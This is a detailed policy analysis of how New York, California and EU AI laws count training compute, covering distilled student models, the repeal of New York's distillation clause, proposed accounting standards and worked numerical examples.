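The Act does not mention permission or payment. If a customer had bought a teacher's outputs and spent $20 million training a similarly capable student on them, the student would have been a frontier model, just as if the teacher's owner had made it. But the customer would have had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models. The student would therefore have had no responsible developer, as can also happen in California when one company trains another's model further.

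The teacher's owner had to describe in its safety protocol how it tested whether someone could use the teacher "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Since a distilled student could be a frontier model, the owner had to consider what its customers might make from the outputs it sold.

A customer close to $100 million would have had to find out whether the teacher qualified, but the Act did not require the teacher's owner to disclose how many operations the teacher's training used or what it cost. A customer could probably have guessed correctly for the largest models, but not for one trained with about 10^26 operations.

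### A student made from outputs taken without permission

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI. New York's clause would have treated a student model trained on these exchanges the same as one trained on purchased outputs. That makes sense for a safety law, because the student's capabilities do not depend on whether anyone paid for the data. A developer who takes outputs without permission may even produce a riskier student, since the developer can leave out the teacher's refusals.

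The Institute for Law & AI argues that "theft" is the wrong word for mass extraction of a model's outputs, because the distiller never breaks in and downloads the model. The December text could have covered such extraction without calling it theft, since its list of safety incidents included "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as well as theft of a model's weights. The teacher's owner would have had to report the extraction if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

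Bores said the clause was largely a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which OpenAI had accused of training on ChatGPT's outputs. He did not think the clause would have covered DeepSeek's V3 model, because he believed the teacher model had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He wanted the clause to cover similar future models, including foreign ones available in New York through an app store.

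The interviewer recalled that DeepSeek had put V3's training cost at about $6 million. At that cost, a company that only distilled models would have had to train 17 frontier models to meet the $100 million requirement and have any duties. It would also have had little reason to admit where its training data came from.

### The March 2026 amendment

New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes a second bill to amend it. Hochul did this with the RAISE Act, and she signed the second bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

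The December text had no such date and was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March. On a literal reading, the distillation clause was therefore in force for eight days before the amendment postponed the whole Act.

The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the December text and adopts California's definition of a frontier model, including its sentence on counting later training. It has no distillation clause or dollar threshold for compute. California's $500 million revenue test now determines who is a large frontier developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two states' scopes as identical, except that New York requires a connection to the state and exempts academic research.

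In some ways the new definition is broader. By Heim and Koessler's figures, training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs about $84 million. Such a model fell below the old cost threshold but is a frontier model under the new definition.

Some summaries of the change are misleading. The National Law Review describes the amended law as combining the new revenue test with the old $100 million threshold and distillation clause, but New York never enacted that combination. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists changes to the revenue threshold, the penalties and the effective date, but omits the removal of the distillation clause.

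### The reasons given

Nobody involved seems to have publicly explained why New York removed this clause. Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). That criticism fits the distillation clause well, but she did not mention the clause. The agreed changes quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) concern safety frameworks, incident reports and a new state office. The legislative findings in the amending bill do not mention distillation either.

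The clause probably disappeared because the governor started from a different text. City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a nearly verbatim copy of California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its text with California's. The sponsors then negotiated to keep some of their own provisions, but the distillation clause was not among those kept. There seems to be no public record of whether they fought for it.

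Industry groups had objected to the distillation clause. The American Innovators Network, a startup group, complained that the bill covered distilled models costing only $5 million. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, warned legislative leaders in a letter about obligations on companies that "build AI derived from frontier models". After the signing, the American Innovators Network thanked Hochul in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* for recognising the needs of small companies, but did not mention distillation. Tech:NYC (2025), another industry group, welcomed the alignment with California because it made expectations clearer for companies that operate in several states. Safety groups do not seem to have commented publicly on the clause's removal.

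### The case for the clause

Bores said that without the clause, the bill would no longer cover anything like DeepSeek. Legislators use compute as a proxy for capability, and distillation weakens the connection between the two. DistilBERT, for example, nearly matched its teacher with a small fraction of the computation. A law that counts only the student's operations will miss some models that are nearly as capable as those it covers. New York's clause applied only when the student had capabilities similar to its teacher's, which is when the student's own count is most misleading.

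The clause also made it harder to avoid the Act by keeping the teacher private. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses it only internally and sells a student trained with 3 × 10^25. Under the amended law, the company need not publish a transparency report for either model, because it does not release the teacher and the student is not a frontier model. A large frontier developer must still assess the risks of using the teacher internally and send summaries to the state, but these duties do not cover the student that the public uses. The December text covered the student if its capabilities were similar to the teacher's, and also treated most internal use of the teacher as deployment.

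### The case for removing it

The clause was vague about when a student model's capabilities were "similar or equivalent" to its teacher's. The Act did not say which tests to use, and a student might match its teacher in coding but not in biology. Developers also could not know before training whether a student would meet the standard, but this was a smaller problem because the main duties began at deployment, when they could test it.

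The clause may also have covered very few models. In June 2025, Zvi asked OpenAI's model o3-pro how many existing distilled models had cost more than $5 million. Its answer was probably none, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. Its forecast was that about six companies other than the frontier laboratories would be making such models by 2029. An AI model's guess is weak evidence, especially as companies rarely publish these costs. But the $100 million requirement also suggests that the clause added little coverage, since most of the companies with duties for a distilled model would already have had duties for its teacher.

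Sharing a definition also lets a developer make one count for both New York and California, whereas the old clause would have required a separate investigation of each student model's teacher. This is a good argument for a common rule, but it does not show that California's rule is better.

The clause addressed a real weakness in compute thresholds but was poorly designed to catch the outside distillers Bores had in mind. Its removal matters most for student models made by the large laboratories, which could have complied with it most easily.

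### Distilled models that the amended law still covers

Under California's definition, a distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations, or if it starts from a trimmed copy of its teacher's weights and the combined training exceeds that number. The law does not cover a student that starts from random weights and takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train, regardless of how capable it is or who owns the teacher.

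The state might argue that a distilled version of a flagship model is a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" and so needs its own transparency report. That argument is weak if the distilled model shares no weights with the flagship, even if the company sells both under the same name.

As in California, it is uncertain whether the operations used to generate a teacher's outputs count towards the student's total. New York can settle this more easily, because the new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act. The office could specify whether generating training data counts as computing for a training run. It probably could not add the compute used to train the teacher to the student's total, since that would change the definition the legislature adopted. From 2028 the office must also report annually and recommend any changes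 to the law, so it could propose restoring a distillation clause.

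## Proposed accounting standards for training compute

Statutes usually define training compute in a sentence or two, if at all, and several groups have proposed more detailed standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would count the compute used to train the released model and little else. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, proposes counting the compute used in the whole project behind a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), proposes adjusting the count or the threshold when a developer uses a technique that saves training compute.

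### The industry brief

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, published its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute in 2024 and does not seem to have revised it. The Forum accepts compute as a stand-in for capability only until better measures mature, and would prefer compute to be one of several triggers for testing a model directly.

Developers could calculate the total from the model's design or from hardware records. In the hardware method the Forum describes, a developer multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed, with no allowance for utilisation. At typical utilisation rates, the result would be 1.7 to 5 times the actual figure. This is acceptable for a first check, because a model whose overestimated total is below the threshold is certainly below it. A developer closer to the threshold would need the method based on the model's design, which the Forum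 considers more precise.

Like the European Commission, the Forum leaves out recomputed activations, and nobody seems to object.

Discarded branches are more contentious. Developers often try several versions of a model and abandon most of them, and the Forum would not count these because the final model does not "explicitly" include information from them. But a developer can abandon a branch after using it to write training data for the final model. For example, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, then used its best answers, after some rewriting, to start training R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero took 101,000 of the project's 147,000 chip-hours, and R1's own training took 41,000. R1 contains none of R1-Zero's weights, so a developer in this position could call R1-Zero a discarded branch and leave out more than two thirds of the compute. The brief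 does not mention synthetic data or teacher models, so it is unclear whether the Forum would count R1-Zero.

When a developer combines several models and trains the result further, the Forum would treat them as one model and count all the computation. It would count models separately if they work together but were never trained together, such as a chat model and a safety filter. This rule is easy to apply, but it gives developers a reason to avoid training components together.

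Two recommendations would reduce paperwork. Developers could ignore small items, such as the operations that normalise intermediate results, if the omissions together changed the total by less than 5%. The AI Office used the same figure in its consultation paper. If several variants of one base model exceeded a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in each six-month period. The Forum argues that assessing every variant would cost a lot and reveal little. However, the developer could choose the best variant by its own overall judgement, and that variant might not be the most dangerous. For example, a version trained on biology could score worse on general tests and still deserve more attention.

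### Counting the whole project

Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose seven principles that start by counting the compute used in the whole development project, including the training of teacher models. A company that trains a large model privately and sells only a distilled version would have to count the compute used to train both.

The proposed standards would exempt freely available outside resources, unless the developer using them had recently released them itself. Without that exception, a company could publish a teacher model or a data set, then use it and count none of the compute spent making it. The European exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data seems to allow this. Even with the exception, a company could ask a friendly partner to publish the resource. The exception's effect also depends on how long a release counts as recent.

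The exemption for freely available models makes this proposal narrower than the European rule in one respect. Thomson Reuters built its model on Qwen, which anyone can download. The new model's total includes Qwen's training under the European guidelines, but probably would not under the seven principles. The proposal is broader than the European rule for a student model trained on the answers of a closed commercial model. The European Commission exempts the teacher's training, but the principles appear to require the student's developer to count it because the teacher is not freely available.

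Work done purely for safety would also be exempt, so that developers have no reason to cut it to stay under a threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, raises the same concern about the European rule, warning that a cumulative count could lead developers to avoid minor safety changes. Erben and colleagues object that safety training is hard to separate from other training. Limiting the exemption to work done "purely" for safety partly answers this objection, but developers would still have to classify training that makes a model both more obedient and more useful. The compute involved is usually small enough to matter only to a developer just below the threshold.

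Casper, Bailey and Schreier would allow estimates and require an itemised report. Itemising may be their most useful suggestion, because it does not depend on agreement about their other proposals. A regulator who receives separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and teacher models can calculate the total under any rule and see if a developer left something out. The European Commission requires only a single figure, which is not enough to do either.

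### The cost of DeepSeek-V3

Their example of a misleading total is the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3, an open model. The figure, less than $6 million, excluded the cost of another model whose outputs were used to train DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's papers confirm the omission but suggest that it was small.

DeepSeek (2024) reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments, but did not list the teacher model, whose outputs were used in training, among the exclusions.

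In post-training, V3 learned to reason partly from answers generated by "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". DeepSeek also trained specialised models for areas such as coding and mathematics, and used them to generate the final training examples. The 5,000 hours cannot include all of this if the internal R1 model was similar to the R1 that DeepSeek later released, because R1-Zero alone took 20 times as many hours.

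DeepSeek later put the cost of R1 at $294,000, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes as a new figure at the time. It covers R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of fine-tuning data, but not the pretraining of the base model. R1 has the same base model as V3, so if the internal teacher used it too, teacher and student share one pretraining run. The table shows how much the result depends on counting that run only once. The last row assumes that final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research and development compute as Denain and Wu estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai.

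| What the total includes | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3's official training | 2.79 million | $5.6 million |
| V3 and a teacher like R1, with shared pretraining counted once | 2.94 million | $5.9 million |
| V3 and a teacher like R1, with shared pretraining counted twice | 5.72 million | $11.4 million |
| All research and development compute, if final runs were 12 to 23% of it | 12 to 23 million | $25 to $45 million |

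If the shared run is counted only once, adding the teacher model raises the total by about 5%, which is still below $6 million. Omitting experiments probably lowered the total far more than omitting the teacher did, but the range is only a rough guide because DeepSeek may work differently from the other two companies.

Training the teacher model could have taken more compute than the table suggests. DeepSeek has not said whether the internal R1 matched the released one or was built on the same base. It also used an older model, V2.5, to write answers on subjects such as creative writing. DeepSeek had itself released V2.5 only a few months earlier, so the seven principles would probably require it to count the compute used to train V2.5 as well.

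DeepSeek also used V3 to train R1, reusing some of V3's fine-tuning data and having V3 judge some of R1's answers. When two models help to train each other, a whole-project count needs a rule against double counting, like the one in the withdrawn federal export rule.

None of this would have changed V3's legal status in Europe. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. The example still shows how a published total can mislead readers.

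### Fine-tuning above 15%

When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, Executive Order 14110 was still in force, and it did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. They feared that a developer would train a model to just below 10^26 operations, then continue training and call it fine-tuning. But they did not want to count every small change, because the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, far too many for a regulator to track.

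Their solution was to count fine-tuning only if it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, in one step or several together. They derived the figure from experiments that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, which measured how prediction error falls as pretraining compute grows:

error ∝ compute^(−0.15)

The errors in those experiments varied by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore took a fall of 2% as the smallest that they could confidently attribute to extra training. Solving for the compute gives

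0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%.

This derivation has several weaknesses. In the Chinchilla formula, part of the error is a floor that no amount of training removes. The exponent of 0.15 describes only the rest, so lowering the total error by 2% would take far more than 15% extra compute. The calculation also finds the smallest improvement that researchers could detect, which may be much smaller or much larger than the smallest one that matters for safety. Finally, it assumes that fine-tuning works like additional pretraining on general text.

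Reinforcement learning for reasoning does not work that way. R1's post-training took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3, so the 15% rule would ignore it, yet the two models' scores differ widely:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
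| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

Some of the gain comes from R1's longer answers, but V3 had already learned from an R1 model, which narrows the gap. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite an exception, a fine-tuning method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1% of its pretraining compute.

The rule also makes the count jump at 15% of pretraining compute. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations. If fine-tuning adds 1.4 × 10^25, just under 15%, the count stays at 9.5 × 10^25 although the true total is 1.09 × 10^26. If it adds 1.5 × 10^25, all the fine-tuning counts and the model is over the threshold.

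The European Union and California now count fine-tuning of any size by the model's own developer, so adopting the 15% rule would narrow their counts. Developments since 2024 have made the rule less useful for its original purpose of finding the point at which a model gains new general abilities. Its best remaining use may be deciding which changes are too small to track.

### Reused and expanded models

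Pistillo and Villalobos propose two solutions for distilled models. A law could cover a student model whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, as New York's repealed clause did, but without that clause's conditions on cost and capability. Or it could lower the threshold in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. They estimate that distillation reduces compute by up to about tenfold, so the threshold for a distilled model would fall to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the European Union.

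The tenfold figure combines measurements of different things. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but a model's size is not its training compute. Orca, a model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, which would show a tenfold saving only if the two were equally capable. Other figures come from reinforcement learning. In one experiment, agents with teachers needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch.

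A regulator needs to know how much compute a developer would have used to train an equally good model without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos plot one such comparison for language models, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Dividing the American threshold by the same factor of 2.5 would lower it to 4 × 10^25. This estimate, too, comes from much smaller models than those the laws target.

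The two solutions could treat DeepSeek-V3 differently. The second would cover it because its own count of 3.3 × 10^24 exceeds the lowered European threshold of 10^24. The first would not cover it if its teacher was similar to the released R1, since the teacher would then be far below 10^25. Lowering the threshold tenfold seems excessive for a model that used its teacher only in post-training, which took 0.2% of the reported hours. To be workable, the second solution would need to require a minimum share of teacher data, such as the 10% in the federal export rule, or make the threshold reduction grow with that share.

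A similar proposal covers expanded models, in which a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. This takes less compute than training a model of the larger size from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos found savings of 20 to 76% in published experiments. They suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^25 in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings. But the 76% figure comes from a small image model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two small language models. A single discount would therefore be too large for some developers and too small for others. The European Union already counts the compute behind the reused weights, so a discount there would be an extra adjustment.

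### Counting inference

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute during inference, when the model runs. The model can write many solutions and select the best, or reason at length before answering. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to 1 million times more per request can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase.

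One proposed standard would convert inference above a normal level into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the count. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 for inference. If it uses 10^15 instead, its training count is multiplied by 100, to 10^26, which is above the European threshold. The proposal describes the increase in inference as three orders of magnitude, but going from 10^11 to 10^15 is four.

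The baseline of 10^11 operations is a bigger problem. A model trained efficiently with 10^24 operations has roughly 100 billion parameters, so it uses about 10^11 operations to generate one token. But Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as the amount used for a whole request. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10^14 operations, a thousand times the baseline, so a literal reading would apply the hundredfold adjustment to almost any chatbot. A usable rule would have to define a normal answer for each kind of task.

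Some estimates of how much inference compute can replace training compute come from experiments in which a model made many attempts at a problem and researchers measured how often the best attempt was correct. Making many attempts works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer, but less well where it is hard to tell which attempt is best. Reinforcement learning also teaches reasoning models to make better use of long answers, so the value of extra inference compute now depends partly on the training it is supposed to replace.

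A legal threshold also needs a responsible person and a date. Users and other companies often decide how long a model reasons, so if inference compute counted, the same weights could be above the threshold in one product and below it in another, and a developer could not calculate the total before training. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that enforcement would be difficult, since hundreds of models are large enough for extra inference to matter in mathematics and coding. They also note that high running costs may discourage developers from using inference to avoid a law.

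Counting inference compute would still miss some of what makes a deployed model capable. Epoch AI points out that tools such as web search and coding environments improve results without adding training compute. A direct test of the finished product can measure all these effects together, which seems better than converting each into operations.

### A wide count or a narrow one

The main argument for a wide count is that it is harder to game. For example, Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a company could keep a large teacher model private and sell only its student model. Supporters of a narrow count can reply that compute was meant only as a first filter, and that capability tests would reveal a strong student. But a company below every threshold may have no duty to run those tests or report the results. A wide count also creates new loopholes, since every exemption, such as the one for safety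 work, gives developers a reason to relabel their computation.

A narrow count is easier to calculate. The industry position paper on the European guidelines argues that developers rarely use a whole synthetic data set and cannot isolate the compute behind the part they use. The European Commission avoided this difficulty by counting discarded samples too, so the developer needs only the total. Other uses of models are harder to account for. Epoch AI notes that Moonshot used models to build entire training environments for Kimi K2, including the tasks and grading criteria, and that developers also use models to filter and rewrite data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would answer that estimates are good enough. That is reasonable for a developer's own models, but an outsider's estimate of the compute used to train a rival's teacher model could be several times too high or too low.

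Another objection is that a wide count includes the same training run in the totals of many models. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils it into five students, using 10^25 for each. The company has performed 2.5 × 10^26 operations, but the students' totals add up to 1.05 × 10^27. This would be unfair if the company paid a tax on each operation, but a threshold only classifies models. Even narrow rules count a pretraining run again for every version that reuses its weights. The objection is stronger for weak students, as it was under the federal export rule, though a similarity test like New York's could exclude them.

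Wide counts can also penalise research. Suppose two laboratories train identical models with final runs of 5 × 10^25 operations each, but one of them first uses 6 × 10^25 on experiments. If experiments count, only the more careful laboratory crosses 10^26. It is hard to see why one of two identical models should be subject to stricter duties, even if supporters of a wide count are right that experiments often make the final run more efficient, so that leaving them out understates what went into the model. A legislature that did count experiments would also need a higher threshold, since development work often takes several times as much compute as the final run.

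The objections are weakest when the same company trained both the teacher and the student. The company has the records, the student benefits directly from the teacher, and the teacher's training is not a failed experiment. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue persuasively for including such teachers, but much less persuasively for counting everything else in a project. Epoch AI suggests avoiding part of the dispute by regulating the organisation instead of each model. A law could then apply to a company because of its total compute, without anyone having to decide how much of the teacher's training to count towards each student.

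## One teacher and one student model counted under each rule

Suppose a company trains a large teacher model, uses it to generate data, and trains a smaller student model partly on that data. The company keeps the data private, and the student starts from random weights.

The teacher has 500 billion active parameters. Its pretraining took 1.6 × 10^26 operations and its reinforcement learning took another 4 × 10^25, for a total of 2 × 10^26. This exceeds the thresholds in Europe, California and New York, so only the student's status is in doubt.

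The student has 50 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, of which the teacher wrote 5 trillion. The standard formulas give:

running the teacher: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24

pretraining the student: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^24

The teacher generates only a third of the data, but running it takes slightly more computation than pretraining the student, because the teacher has ten times as many parameters.

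Finally, the student receives 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning. That is enough for 2.5 trillion tokens of rollouts at the 8 operations per parameter given in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*.

### The student's five totals

| Operations included | Student's total | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 4.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| All of the student's own training | 5.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
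| European count, synthetic data private | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| European count, synthetic data public | 5.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Whole project, with the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

All five totals are far above 10^23, so in Europe the student is a general-purpose model however the company counts.

The European presumption of systemic risk applies to the student only because the data is private. If the company published the 5 trillion tokens, the count would fall by almost half and the presumption would no longer apply, although the model would be the same.

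California and New York clearly count the student's own training, 5.5 × 10^24 operations. Whether they also count running the teacher is uncertain, but the total with the teacher included is still only about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. The uncertainty would matter only for a much bigger student or one trained on far more synthetic data.

Only the whole-project total passes 10^26, and no law in force uses that total. The withdrawn US export rule would have produced the same figure. About 27% of the student's training operations involve the teacher's private data, well above the rule's 10% threshold, so the company would have had to add the teacher's training compute to the student's if the teacher's weights were unpublished.

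A whole-project count could be even higher, because it also includes experiments. If final runs took the 10 to 23% share that Denain and Wu estimate, the whole project would total 9 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 operations, or somewhat less if the experiments used their chips less efficiently.

To account for distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold tenfold instead of raising the student's compute count. They would count the student's reinforcement learning because it is 22% of its pretraining, above their 15% cut-off, which makes the total 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This is above the lowered European threshold of 10^24 but below the lowered American one of 10^25.

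### The European margin of error

The student's European total is only 5% above the threshold, within the 30% margin of error that the European Commission (2025) allows. If the company reports 1.05 × 10^25, the true total could be from 7.4 × 10^24 to 1.37 × 10^25. The company must still notify the Commission, because its best estimate is above the threshold.

The margin matters more to a company that does not own the teacher. Suppose an unrelated company buys the 5 trillion tokens, trains the same student on them, and has to guess the teacher's size. If it guesses 300 billion active parameters instead of 500 billion, it estimates 3 × 10^24 operations for generating the data and 8.5 × 10^24 in total. The true total is 24% higher, which is within the margin, so the estimate is acceptable and the company has no reason to notify. If it guessed 250 billion, its estimate would be 8 × 10^24, just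 outside the margin.

If the synthetic data were left out altogether, the true total would be 91% higher than the reported 5.5 × 10^24, so the company could not explain the omission as imprecision.

### New York's $5 million test

The teacher qualifies as a frontier model under New York's original text, since 2 × 10^26 operations cost about $140 million even at Heim and Koessler's low prices. The distillation clause covers the student if its capabilities are similar enough to the teacher's and its own compute costs more than $5 million.

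Denain and Wu convert operations into money as follows:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They use the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip, 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, pretraining the student takes 5.1 million chip-hours and costs $10.1 million. At the same price and 10% utilisation, reinforcement learning takes 2.8 million chip-hours and costs $5.6 million. Both utilisation rates are within their ranges. The total of $15.7 million is more than three times New York's limit. Reinforcement learning accounts for 18% of the operations but 36% of the cost, because it runs the chips further below their peak speed than pretraining does.

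Across the full ranges of price and utilisation, the student costs between $7.5 million and $42 million to train, so it always meets the cost test. Other published figures give mixed results. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the student costs $3.9 million and falls outside the clause. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their Thomson model's final training run at under $450,000 for 4.6 × 10^23 operations on newer chips. At that rate, the student would cost up to $5.4 million, almost exactly at the limit. But that rate depends on unusually high utilisation, and at a uniform 30% the student would cost up to $11.6 million.

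So the student probably passes, but the result of a test in dollars depends on how efficiently a developer runs its chips. An efficient developer could train this student for less than $5 million, while a less efficient one could spend three times as much on the same model.

### How Epoch AI described the shift in 2025

Epoch AI described the problem in a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, whose models the thresholds cover. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute, so counting pretraining alone gave nearly the full total. By 2025, developers were relying more on reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation.

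The main example was o1-high, which raised GPT-4o's score on a set of difficult mathematics problems from 50% to 95% with little extra compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, another example, improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that this took a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model, V3. DeepSeek's own figures suggest much less, with R1-Zero using about 4% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. The gain per operation was therefore even larger than the article claimed, but the shift in compute was smaller.

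The article also reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pretraining, and could soon make up most of the total. Reasoning training could not keep growing that fast for long, because a tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase in a year, and no company would have enough chips for that once reasoning training had become a large expense.

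Generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which Epoch AI called a relatively extreme case. Epoch AI's model database counts compute for pretraining and post-training but not for synthetic data. It would list the hypothetical student model at 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a regulator using the database to find models above 10^25 FLOP would miss it.

### The make-up of training compute in 2026

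The leading American companies do not seem to publish a breakdown of their training compute, so the best figures for 2026 come from smaller developers.

| Model | Share of compute | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | Post-training: 0.6% | All training operations |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters, reasoning version | Post-training: about 8% | Chip-hours for pretraining and post-training |
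| Thomson, large version | Reinforcement learning: 44% | Operations added to Alibaba's Qwen |
| Thomson, small version | Reinforcement learning: 48% | Operations added to Alibaba's Qwen |
| Composer 2.5 | Additional training and reinforcement learning: 85% | All compute, including the base model |

The two models with the smallest shares are those whose developers did their own pretraining. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives the number of operations for each stage to classify the model under the European rules. Post-training took 4,000 of roughly 250,000 chip-hours. Its share of operations was even smaller, because the chips spent much of that time generating text at low utilisation.

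The Thomson shares are high mainly because Chen and colleagues count only the compute used after the Qwen checkpoint. The shares also include the chips that graded rollouts, which account for 10% of the small version's total. The larger Qwen model has 17 billion active parameters, so every 10 trillion tokens of pretraining took about 10^24 operations. If Alibaba used 30 trillion tokens, Thomson's reinforcement learning would be about 6% of the total with pretraining included, instead of 44%.

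Composer 2.5 is the clearest case of later training outweighing pretraining, even counting the base model's training. Cursor's 85% figure for later training combines reinforcement learning with continued pretraining, so the share of reinforcement learning alone is unknown. If the percentage refers to operations, Composer 2.5 is above the European threshold of 10^25 operations as long as its base model, Kimi K2.5, took more than 1.5 × 10^24 to train. Kimi K2.5 probably took more than that, since the older DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24. Counting only pretraining could therefore miss a model that is well above the threshold.

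There is only indirect evidence about the largest laboratories. Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis that these laboratories are concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning, and that this has produced the main recent gains in capability. They may be right about the trend, but this does not establish what share of compute reinforcement learning uses.

Theoretical work also leaves it unclear how reinforcement learning's share of training compute will change. The experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* suggest that the share should grow as total compute grows. But *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in which pretraining always gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement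 learning rises with the budget at first and then falls. Both results come from systems far smaller than the models these laws target, so neither is a safe basis for a rule that assumes a fixed split.

Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, describes small models trained entirely on generated text, with no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Generating the data took 10,804 chip-hours, and training took 4,936. The models are far too small to reach any of the thresholds. If they were counted, the European exemption would let PleIAs leave out the data generation, more than two thirds of the chip time, because it published the data.

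Distillation is the hardest share to estimate. Chen and colleagues say they avoided large-scale distillation, partly because a student can rarely surpass its teacher. In Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model acts as its own teacher. When it makes a mistake during a rollout, such as calling a tool that does not exist, the developers insert a hint at that point and run the model again. They then train the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gave with the hint. The extra passes with the hint probably count under the European rule, since they contribute to the model's capabilities, but Cursor does not say how many there were.

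### Which choice moves the count most

Whether to count the teacher's training affects the hypothetical student model's total far more than any other decision. Each entry in the table starts from the European total of 1.05 × 10^25 and changes one thing about the count or about how the company made the student.

| Change | New total | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10^26 | 20 times higher |
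| Generate ten tokens for each one kept | 5.55 × 10^25 | 5.3 times higher |
| Use the teacher's probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens, instead of text it wrote | 2.05 × 10^25 | About twice as high |
| Leave out running the teacher | 5.5 × 10^24 | About half |
| Leave out reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^24 | 10% lower |

The second row follows from the Commission's rule that discarded samples count. A company that keeps only a small share of the synthetic data it generates can multiply its counted compute without changing the student's size or the amount of data the student trains on. The third row assumes that the Commission counts a teacher's forward passes even when the teacher generates no text, which is likely but unconfirmed.

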